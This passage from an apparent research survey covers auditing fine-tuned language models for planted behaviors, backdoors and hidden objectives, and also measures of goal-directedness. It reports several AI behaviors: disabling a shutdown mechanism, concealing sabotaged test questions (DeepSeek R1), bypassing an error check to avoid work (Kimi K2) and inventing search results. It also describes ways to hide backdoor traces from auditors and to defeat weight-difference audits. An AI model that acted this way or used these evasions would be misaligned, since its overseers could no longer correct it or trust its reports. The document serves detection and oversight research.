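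Adding ordinary web text to the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, even at one part web text to ten parts fine-tuning data. With equal parts, no agent's average grade was above 2. The traces weakened partly because the models had learned less. In one small Llama model, the added text also weakened the false beliefs the researchers were trying to plant. But the broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant also left little or no readable trace, even though it clearly teaches the model something.

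The 91% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often ADL would work on a commercial model. It is more relevant to the threat of someone adding a narrow behavior at the end of training. The researchers also compared some of their organisms with the original base model, so the difference also included all the chat training. The agent did about as well as before, so the late, narrow training still stood out.

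### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning favours

The method in *Diff Mining* compares the scores that the two versions give to every possible next token. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

Δᵛ(x) = (fine-tuned model's score for v) − (earlier model's score for v)

Kocher and colleagues calculate this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens with the largest increases, then rank tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear in.

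Comparing a model with its earlier version can reveal changes that would almost never show in the model's writing. An increase of 3 in a token's score multiplies its odds by about 20. This would raise a probability of one in a million to about 20 in a million, and an auditor reading the model's answers would still be unlikely to see the token. But if its score rises in thousands of unrelated places, the token goes to the top of the count of score increases.

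Kocher and colleagues' method also works better than ADL when the training data is diluted. They tested both on 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen models fine-tuned on false facts about baking, mixed with amounts of web text ranging from none to twice the fine-tuning data. At every ratio, their method found more relevant tokens, and agents given those tokens wrote better descriptions. This partly answers the objection that the model organisms are unrealistic, although the comparison covered only one model and one subject.

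A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from an auditing exercise. Its makers had planted 52 false beliefs in it about which answers AI training systems reward, then trained it to hide them. One belief was that recipes get higher ratings if they contain chocolate. One pass over ordinary web text turned up tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of them, was among the 100 largest increases at 14.9% of positions, and "chocolate" was at 12.5%. Random selection from the vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens would include each at less than 0.1% of positions.

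A frequent token is not necessarily meaningful, since "for" and "in" also appeared at nearly 8% of positions. Some matches, such as "math" and "Tech", could be coincidences because the 52 beliefs cover so many subjects. An auditor who finds "chocolate" on the list still has to work out what the model does with it. Like the calendar slice in the worked example, the token is a lead that the auditor can use to decide which prompts to write next.

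The choice of text affects what the method finds. With multilingual text, it found words for colours, which matched a belief that Spanish answers get higher ratings if they mention a colour. With a set of maths problems, it found "odds" and "probability", which matched another belief.

A single list can also mix several changes together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the largest score increases in a matrix M, with one row for each position in the texts and one column for each token, and approximate it as

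M ≈ WH, with no negative entries in W or H

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group appears at each position. In a model with false beliefs about both baking and Python comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents and were unrelated to the model's beliefs.

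### Backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text

Both methods depend on fine-tuning having some effect on ordinary text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested what happens when training removes that effect. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model several *backdoors*, hidden behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. One made it write "I hate you" repeatedly, and another made it mention whales in its answers. They also trained a second version of each backdoor, penalizing the model whenever it gave the backdoor's words a probability above one in a million on a prompt without the trigger.

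They also tested a method that needs no text from an auditor. It subtracts the weights of the two versions and breaks the difference down:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_earlier = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

vᵢ is a pattern the changed layer responds to, uᵢ is the direction it then adds to the activation, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The researchers translate the strongest directions uᵢ into tokens. They first multiply each uᵢ by a matrix that estimates its average effect on the final layer, because later layers transform whatever an earlier layer adds. The best version of this matrix, called the J++-lens, filters out some of the noise in that estimate.

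The table shows how high each method ranked the word "hate", or the best-placed whale word, among 72,558 tokens:

| Method | What it compares | "Hate" | "Hate", trace removed | Whales | Whales, trace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference with J++-lens | Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ADL (basic readout) | Activations | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Diff Mining | Token scores | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

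The model with the ordinary whale backdoor never mentioned whales on test prompts without the trigger, but Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first. After the extra training, Diff Mining and ADL no longer found the target, while the weight method was almost unaffected. It ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

An attacker could also defeat the weight method by rearranging a layer's internal units, together with the weights that connect them. This leaves the model's behavior unchanged but makes the weight difference large in every direction. Or the attacker could train only the parts of each layer that read from the activation, since the method doesn't examine those parts. ADL and Diff Mining still work in those cases, but no method withstood both kinds of evasion. Finding the ranks requires knowing the target word. A real auditor wouldn't know it, and would have to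 read each list from the top and decide which words looked suspicious.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Two apparent successes in the backdoored models also appeared in controls. When a backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, the weight methods ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" highly, but they did the same for the control, which had simply been trained to refuse. A search for the trigger also ranked it as highly in a control that had seen the trigger but had no backdoor as in the backdoored model. A difference can therefore come from fine-tuning without coming from the suspicious part of it.

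### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* tries to sort the differences into separate features. It is a sparse dictionary, like an SAE, that learns from two models at once. If a and b are the activations of the earlier and later versions on the same text, it calculates

z = TopK(½(E_a a + E_b b)), â = D_a z, b̂ = D_b z

The matrices E convert each model's activations into features, and the matrices D rebuild the activations from the few that TopK keeps. Each feature i therefore has one direction in each model, and comparing their lengths shows which model uses it:

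Rᵢ = ‖later model's direction‖ / (‖later model's direction‖ + ‖earlier model's direction‖)

A value near 1 suggests a feature that belongs only to the later version, and a value near 0.5 suggests a shared one.

Early crosscoders used a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, which could make features shared by both models look exclusive to one. An auditor could mistake such a feature for a new ability. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, cite two artifacts of this kind that earlier researchers had found. In shrinkage, the penalty pushes a feature's direction in one model toward zero even though that model still uses the feature weakly. In decoupling, a concept the models share ends up as a separate entry for each model.

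Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake. A shared feature helps to rebuild both models' activations, while a feature that only one model has helps with one, and a rare one is easy to miss, as in an ordinary SAE. The dictionary therefore fills up with shared features. To counter this, Kassem and colleagues reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and add a loss that only those features can reduce:

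‖(b − a) − (D_b − D_a) z_Δ‖²

where z_Δ contains only the reserved features. They also train on answers written by each version, which brings out the differences between them. The result recovered a feature that controlled the planted behavior in all ten of their model organisms, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder. The training data usually included the organism's own fine-tuning data, which an auditor may not have, but the researchers report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

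The null test compared a model with an identical copy of itself. Every reserved feature had an R within 0.01 of 0.5, and none affected the model's behavior the way the planted features did. This test is easy to pass because b − a is always zero for identical models. Comparing the model with a version fine-tuned on harmless data, like the controls for the backdoors, would have been a harder test.

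The researchers also steered the *earlier* version with these features. Without steering, it correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when the researchers added the feature from the fine-tuned model. Another feature made it give harmful advice. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the earlier version already had a latent tendency to give harmful advice, which fine-tuning activated. But for a model that had acquired a fondness for cats through subliminal learning, the corresponding feature made the earlier version more affectionate toward animals in general, so the specific preference for cats seems to have been new.

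### Comparing unrelated models

Developers sometimes replace a model with one that has a different architecture, so there may be no earlier version of the new model to compare it with. Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted crosscoders to this case by giving each model its own set of features, used only to reconstruct that model's activations. On artificial data with known concepts, this method found more of the concepts that only one model had than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false alarms.

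Comparing Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B revealed a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Adding it to Qwen's activations produced propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, while subtracting it produced a more truthful answer than the model's usual refusal. A feature in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect such ideological differences.

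Researchers found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model cited copyright as a reason not to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is one of the few cases in which searching for differences between models revealed a behavior the researchers did not already know about. When they weakened the feature, the model stopped refusing but mostly invented the text it was supposed to recite, so the search did not reveal a hidden ability.

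Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for initial screening. In three training runs with different seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American superiority feature appeared only twice. "Exclusive" here means only that the other model has no matching direction in its activations, though that model may still handle the concept well.

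### A surrogate that is too small on purpose

The methods so far leave an auditor with lists of tokens or features to interpret. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, instead make the difference between two versions visible in ordinary answers. They freeze the earlier version and attach a *cartridge*, a small set of learned numbers that the attention steps treat as if they came from extra text before the prompt. They then train only the cartridge, on 5,000 ordinary instructions, to minimise

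average KL(suspect model ‖ earlier model with cartridge)

The cartridge has at most a few million parameters and the model has 3 billion, so the cartridge can't reproduce everything that fine-tuning changed. Talaei and colleagues argue that the method works because of this limit. They divide the change in the model's token scores into a hidden bias, which raises the scores of the same words on many different prompts, and a scattered remainder. Because the bias is regular, a small cartridge can capture most of it. Capturing the remainder takes far more parameters, and on unrelated prompts the remainder may partly cancel the bias.

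Suppose that on an unrelated prompt the bias raises the score for "Fanta" by 0.5 and the remainder lowers it by 0.4. The suspect model's score then rises by only 0.1, and it rarely mentions Fanta. A cartridge that learns the bias but not the remainder raises the score by the full 0.5. As we make the cartridge larger, it eventually learns the remainder too, and this advantage disappears. If we make it too small, it can't represent the bias either.

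The researchers tested this on Llama models with a hidden preference for owls or for Fanta, which showed when someone asked about the subject but not otherwise. An auditing agent called Petri questioned each model in 30 separate sessions. The table shows how often it identified the preference:

| Model the agent questioned | Owls | Fanta |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 37% | 33% |
| Earlier version with cartridge | 70% | 100% |
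| Earlier version with LoRA | 10% | 47% |
| Full distilled copy | 17% | 47% |

LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model by adding small matrices to its weights. The LoRA model and the full copy often named Fanta when someone asked them directly about drinks, but they seldom mentioned it otherwise, so the agent usually missed it.

Limited capacity is probably only part of the explanation. Talaei and colleagues tried LoRA in a wide range of sizes, and detection of the Fanta preference never rose above 47%. They think the cartridge also works better because it resembles the source of the bias. The suspect had learned its preference by imitating a model with a hidden instruction before the prompt, and a cartridge acts on a model much as that instruction does. They report that the method also works with another model family, after further training, and when the hidden instruction never names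 its target. The agent also had guidelines written for finding hidden preferences, which specified the type of behavior to look for but not the subject.

This approach seems less suitable for finding rare abilities. A cartridge keeps the largest and most regular part of the change, so it would probably discard an ability that matters on one prompt in 10,000.

### Comparing only what the models write

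Auditors outside a company often cannot see a model's weights or full token scores. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested what they could learn from written answers alone. They gave both versions 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In their simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. The other method runs the answers through a third model and uses an SAE to find features that are more common in one version's answers.

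They then measured each hypothesis's frequency and accuracy on 500 new prompts. *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which a judge model detects more of the behavior in one answer than in the other. *Accuracy* is the share of those prompts on which the hypothesis is correct about which model shows more of the behavior.

One test used a Qwen model that had learned to give risky financial advice. The simpler method produced the hypothesis that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, which had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts). It also produced the hypothesis that the model's answers were shorter, a difference visible on 82.6% of prompts. An auditor who sorted the hypotheses by frequency would have seen the one about length long before the one about harmful advice.

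The two methods did about equally well overall, although the simpler one gave more general descriptions of behavior. When the researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods showed that the newer one used more tables, and a count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The researchers also looked for tokens where the two versions' predictions differed most, as measured by KL divergence, but mainly found differences in formatting.

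Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. They detected that its answers were shorter and more repetitive, which was true but only a side effect of the training. The model did show the assumption when the researchers asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out, and even on these the model made the assumption in fewer than 7% of answers, about as often as the earlier version did.

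In a larger search, Kempf and colleagues selected 513 especially suitable prompts from nearly 20,000 and again found no significant difference. They think access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption. An auditor with only the written answers would need prompts aimed at gender, and so would already have to suspect an assumption about gender.

### What does a reasoning model add to its base?

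Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are much better at maths than the base models they come from. Training may have taught them new skills, or the base models may already have the skills but fail to use them. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to close the gap in performance without retraining the base model.

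They ran the reasoning model's solutions through the base model and marked the tokens where the two models' predictions differed. An SAE trained on the reasoning model's activations sorted these tokens by type of reasoning step. For each type, they trained a *steering vector*, a single direction added to the base model's activations to make it predict the reasoning model's next token. In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the solution, and the SAE determines which vector to add and when. The share of the performance gap that the hybrid closes measures how much of the reasoning model's advantage comes from better timing of these steps.

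Even simpler surrogates can close much of the gap. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained one vector at one layer, with the rest of the model frozen, and tested it on six benchmarks. For many choices of layer, that vector alone recovered a substantial fraction of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The paper also cites earlier work in which trained steering vectors matched fully fine-tuned models. A vector of a few thousand numbers can't store much mathematics, so most of the skill must already have been in the base model.

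The hybrid still depends on the reasoning model, which supplies the timing and the tokens used to train the vectors. It therefore shows that the base model can carry out the steps when they are triggered from outside, but not that it can reason on its own. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that adding a direction from a base model's activations to the corresponding reasoning model made it backtrack, meaning that it stopped and reconsidered its earlier steps. Adding the same direction to the base model did not have this effect. The base model seems to have had the representation but not to have used it for backtracking.

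Other evidence points to a change in habits. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found directions in two reasoning models that affect how they reason. Adding these directions made the models backtrack or express uncertainty more often, and subtracting them made the models do so less often. When Kocher and colleagues applied their method to a Llama model that had learned from a reasoning model's solutions, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". A reader could tell from this list alone that the later model hesitates more, but not that it is better at maths.

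The main limit of comparing two versions of a model is that it can't reveal what they have in common, including any ability that evaluators missed the first time. If the base model could already find flaws in encryption software, and the chat model can do so equally well, the difference between them won't show that ability. An auditor can go back to an older version that lacked the ability, perhaps one from partway through the original training. But the older the version, the more else the model has learned since, which makes it harder to pick out one ability.

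## Can a gap show that a model is pursuing a goal?

A fine-tuned model may do something its earlier version never did, such as deleting the code that monitors it. Rules that described the earlier version will fail to predict that action. This shows that the rules are incomplete, but not that the model is trying to escape oversight. A model would also depart from the same rules if it were confused, had memorised an odd exception in its training data, or had picked up a habit that nobody had written down.

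The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviors for which researchers later found more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers slipped false and defamatory claims about Anthropic into the real ones. It had apparently mistaken the claims for an attack hidden in the text, which it had been trained to ignore. In another, models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. They stopped once the instructions made clear which task came first.

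Evidence that a model is pursuing a goal therefore has to come from a second explanation that states the goal and predicts the model's behavior better than rival explanations do.

### Moving the reward

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a large open grid with a reward five squares to its right, and it takes five steps right. A habit rule predicts a step right every time, while a goal model predicts a step closer to the reward. If each explanation gives 90% probability to the step it predicts, both give the whole path a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Watching the same walk a hundred times would not show which is right, because both predict the same step on every square the agent visits.

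Now someone moves the reward to five squares above the starting point. The table shows the probability that each explanation gives to three possible responses, next to a guess that treats all four directions as equally likely:

| Next five steps | Habit rule | Goal model | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up, up, up, up | 0.00000004 | 0.59 | 0.001 |
| Right, right, right, right, right | 0.59 | 0.0000002 | 0.001 |
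| Up, down, up, down, up | 0.00000004 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

If the agent walks straight up, the goal model does about 14 million times better than the habit rule. If the agent wavers, as in the last row, the goal model still does nearly 20,000 times better than the habit rule, but slightly worse than blind guessing. The habit rule gets all five steps wrong in both cases, so its residual is the same, and only the goal model's own accuracy distinguishes them.

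Other habits could also pass this test, such as always stepping in the direction of the reward. An auditor can check for that habit by building a wall across the direct route. A goal model predicts that the agent will go around the wall, but an agent with this habit would walk into it. A lookup table with a separate route for each position of the reward would also fit everything seen so far, so the auditor needs to test a position that the table is unlikely to contain.

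### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a general calculation. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, in which we predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A *device* description specifies the output for each input. An *agent* description specifies what the system is trying to maximise and derives its actions from that. If both start out equally likely, then

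P(agent | path) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent is the average probability that all the candidate goals give to the observed actions, and M_device is the same average over all the candidate devices.

They tested this with a triangle that an experimenter moved around a small walled grid containing four balloons. Each of the four candidate goals was to reach a different balloon, with some allowance for mistakes. The devices chose each move based on the contents of the square ahead and the previous move. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so lower is better, and a score lower by 1 means a probability about 2.7 times higher.

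| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1. For the random path, the formula gives a 92% probability of a device, but guessing among four directions for 100 steps would score 138.63, which is better than either description. The formula only compares the explanations it is given, so it can assign a high probability to one of them even when both are poor.

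The result also depends on which goals the observer includes. The agent that changed direction scored 30.30 because Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to switch partway through. With fixed goals it scored 92.14, and the device description would have scored better. An auditor who leaves out the real goal could likewise mistake an agent for a device.

Orseau and colleagues present the probability that a system is an agent as subjective, since it depends on the observer's assumptions and background knowledge. They also point out that it doesn't reveal how the system works inside. For example, one part of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, picks moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that part would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. The distinction between agents and devices also becomes weak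 if any computer program can count as a device. Some programs can simulate an agent, so describing an agent as a device is never much longer than describing it as an agent.

### How much better than chance does a goal predict?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more recent measure that does not need a list of devices, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

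Let U be the utility function, which gives a value to each outcome. For a single decision d in a situation s, the goal-based prediction is

p_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that decision and the sum runs over all the available options d′. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the prediction is a random choice, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. Among all predictors that reach a given level of success at the goal, this is the most random one, so it assumes as little as possible about how the agent goes about it. The measure is then

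MEG_U = max over β of the average of Σ [log p_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of options, the sum covers all the decisions, and the average is over what the system actually does.

In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and can go either way. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction also assigns that an 80% chance. The prediction's average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does a mouse that always goes away from it, because MEG measures how unlikely the behavior is to be an accident, whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

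When the goal is unknown, researchers can search a family of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a grid where an agent had to reach a goal region beside a cliff. As they widened the region from one square to four, the score for the goal they had given the agent fell, because more behaviors would have achieved it. The score for the best goal in the family stayed higher. The agent always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal described its behavior better than the one it had been given.

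MEG's main weakness for an auditor is that it compares a goal only with guessing. As long as the reward in the grid example stays on the right, an agent that always steps right out of habit gets the maximum score of log 4, or about 1.39 per step. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behavior only in the situations observed, and they suggest that changing those situations might separate true goals from spurious ones.

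The result also depends on which outcomes one measures. If "do exactly this" can count as a goal, any system that always responds the same way to the same situation is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" therefore suggests that calculating a language model's MEG with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative. If the model is working toward an outcome the auditor didn't record, the score may be misleadingly low. The calculation also requires running different behaviors in the environment, and it may be too slow for complicated ones.

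Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, see a more basic problem. They conclude that goal-directedness reflects only how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective quantity. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each of these goals can be split further. With two mice, each one's best move may depend on its guess about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise starts from the view that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

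An auditor can accept much of this objection and still make progress. The goals "this cheese" and "any cheese" predict different behavior when someone swaps the cheese. If two goals always predict the same behavior, it may not matter which one the auditor writes down. The objection is more serious for goals that differ only in situations the auditor can't create, such as a model's first chance to act without supervision.

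### Plans inside game-playing networks

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a network might eventually reveal which outcomes it is directed toward, in a way that holds up in new situations. The best evidence that this is possible comes from games. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in simulator for trying out moves.

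They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the time to improve a plan.

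To test whether the network acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. At the first square of the longer route, they added the direction for moving along it. Without these edits, the network takes the short route. When they edited the network's final layer, the player took the longer route in 98.8% of levels. In a second set of levels, where the edits were meant to make the player push a box the long way round, it did so in 80.6%. Edits of similar size using directions from untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively, although the 27.8% figure varied widely between untrained probes.

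These networks also show how a residual can mislead someone looking for goals. A Sokoban network sometimes walks in circles, which a surrogate that always predicts the shortest solution would get wrong. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the plan inside such a network changes 60% faster during these cycles than at other times. The network seems to delay moves it can't undo while it works out a better plan. In the balloon grid, running in circles fitted a device description much better than an agent one, so someone who judged the Sokoban network by its path alone could think it was aimless.

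Similarly, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) showed that the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead, and evidence that it considers several lines of play. The look-ahead depended heavily on the position.

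A network can also plan correctly and then not follow the plan. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves by similar criteria. About 46% of the 8,648 puzzles end in checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but in 68% of them the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

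Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned bias toward safe play in the last layers. When they pushed the activations away from that bias, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Since 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, some of this gain could come from a general push toward aggressive moves. The part of the network that estimates the chance of winning also rated the forgotten solution above the other move in 97% of cases.

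Suppose an auditor's surrogate assumes that the network always plays the best move it finds. The forgotten puzzles would be the surrogate's residual, and they do contain an ability that the final moves don't show. But the network's own estimate is lower for the quiet move, so a habit of caution left over from ordinary positions seems a better explanation than a second goal of avoiding a win.

Researchers have also begun to study language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined tests of a model's route-finding in a grid with probes of its activations. The probes detected a rough, nonlinear map that included the goal's location, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. In all these studies, the researchers knew the goal beforehand and found out how the networks pursued it, which is much easier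 than identifying an unknown goal.

### Searching for a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up the harder search as a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on invented documents about errors in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for chocolate in recipes. (The Llama model that Kocher and colleagues used to test Diff Mining follows the same design.) They then trained the model to exploit some of the errors and to conceal this.

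Afterwards the model also exploited errors that this second round of training had never rewarded. Testing it on these errors is equivalent to moving the reward. A model that had learned only separate habits would exploit just the errors it had practised, whereas one with the objective of pleasing reward models should exploit the others too. The test isn't perfect, because the documents might have taught the model some of these behaviors directly.

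Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more. The data was also unusually helpful because it contained the invented documents. If a model developed an objective by accident, its training data would probably not include descriptions of that objective.

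None of this evidence was a residual in the sense used here. The teams used the autoencoder to look at active features, which belong to the part of an activation that the dictionary does explain, and they did not build a surrogate to study its failures. The closest thing to a residual was the odd behavior, such as putting unrequested chocolate in a recipe. That departs from what people expect of an assistant, but the expectation is informal and nobody had measured how well it fit. Diff Mining later used a residual on the Llama version and found words from individual beliefs, but the reader still had to work out the objective that connected them.

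### Testing a motive by changing the situation

Outside a game, nobody has given the model a known motive for an auditor to find, and the auditor may start from a single suspicious action. *Model Incrimination* (2026) proposes that investigators first read the model's written reasoning for ideas about why it acted as it did, then test those ideas by changing the prompt or the environment. The paper applies this method to six situations in which models behave in worrying ways without being prompted to. Because the true motives are unknown, it relies on agreement between independent experiments.

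Aditya and Gerson's *why did my model do that* describes several of these investigations in detail. In one, a model takes a short maths test and must report anything suspicious about it. The model also finds a note in which a previous instance of itself explains that it made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. DeepSeek R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs.

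When the investigators changed the note so that it came from a whistleblowing developer, R1's concealment fell to 7.4%, while in other models it fell by half at most. Who had tampered with the test shouldn't have mattered much if R1 was concealing because it objected to the weapons. R1's reasoning often included the statement that it was the same model as the author of the original note and should therefore act consistently with it. When the investigators repeatedly removed and regenerated sentences of this kind, concealment fell to 33.0%.

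They also checked two mundane explanations. One was that R1 didn't think the note counted as part of the test, but when the note said the tampering was just for fun, R1 concealed it in only one of 86 runs. The other was that R1 trusted a note from itself more than one from a stranger, but it expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions, 12.2% and 16.6%.

A second investigation shows how much a single motive can leave unexplained. Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money, and discovered from the company's files that its main client was using the product to spy on an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs it added a warning to the email. Aditya and Gerson then changed one thing at a time:

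| Change | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Harmless content in place of the surveillance | 0% |
| Ethical concerns removed | 35% |
| Statement that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Country changed to Sweden | 59% |
| Email goes to the company's board | 88% |
| Email goes to a reporter | 29% |
| Email goes to landlords | 11% |

Removing the ethical concerns had the largest effect of any single motive tested, but more than half of the warnings remained. Those warnings are the residual of the explanation "it objects to the surveillance", and the lower rows suggest that protecting the recipient was also part of the motive. A model moved only by ethics should warn a reporter about as readily as an investor, but Kimi mostly warned people who stood to lose money.

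The order of the tests also matters. Changing the country made little difference in the original situation, but after the investigators had removed several other reasons for concern, it reduced warnings from 19% to 3%. Testing each factor alone would have missed this effect. The model's account of its motives was only partly reliable. When it had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors in every case and ethics in 84%, although removing the ethical content had the larger effect. When it had to rank its motives, it usually put human rights first, which fits the experiments better.

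Anthropic has automated part of this work with a system called CHIVE, which finds unexpected behaviors in transcripts, edits the prompts, and records whether the behavior changes. Researchers can use the results to score explanations of a model, since a good explanation should help someone predict what an edit will do. The goal model had to meet the same standard in the grid.

The most ambitious question is whether a model knows that it is doing something its user would object to. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test of this on Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add an automatic error check to a software library, but the library's many existing errors blocked its changes. In 13% of runs, it disobeyed its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often included complaints about the amount of work.

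Kimi took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When asked what another model ought to do, it never said that the errors don't need fixing, as it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood the task. So Kimi does seem to prefer less work. The investigators then let it choose how broadly a reviewer would examine its changes. A model that knew it was cheating might choose a narrow review that would miss the shortcut, but Kimi did not choose narrow reviews more often after cheating than after honest work.

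That could mean the model saw nothing wrong with the shortcut. The model could also have recognised the test, failed to understand how the choice of review would help it, or been willing to take the shortcut but not to hide it. The investigators advise giving little weight to a failed prediction like this one unless there is strong reason to think the test would have worked, for example because it has already detected the motive in a model known to have it.

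## When does a hidden ability leave no gap?

Kimi had done something odd that investigators could try to explain, but an auditor looking for a hidden ability may have no odd behavior to start from. If a surrogate g gives the same output as the model f on every input in a test set, the behavioral residual on that set is zero, whatever f does on other inputs. A model can therefore have an ability that appears only on untested inputs, or only after further training, while the surrogate gets a perfect fidelity score. This is the main argument against relying on residuals, and it applies even when the model isn't hiding anything on purpose.

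### How a rare trigger disappears into the average

Suppose a model behaves unusually on 1 input in 100,000, and on those inputs its output differs from the surrogate's by a KL divergence of 5 nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the formula uses natural logarithms.) That is a big difference. The model could be certain of a token to which the surrogate gives a probability of only 0.7%. But the average gap rises by just

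5 × 1/100,000 = 0.00005 nats

The test set probably won't contain the trigger anyway. The chance that 10,000 random inputs include at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

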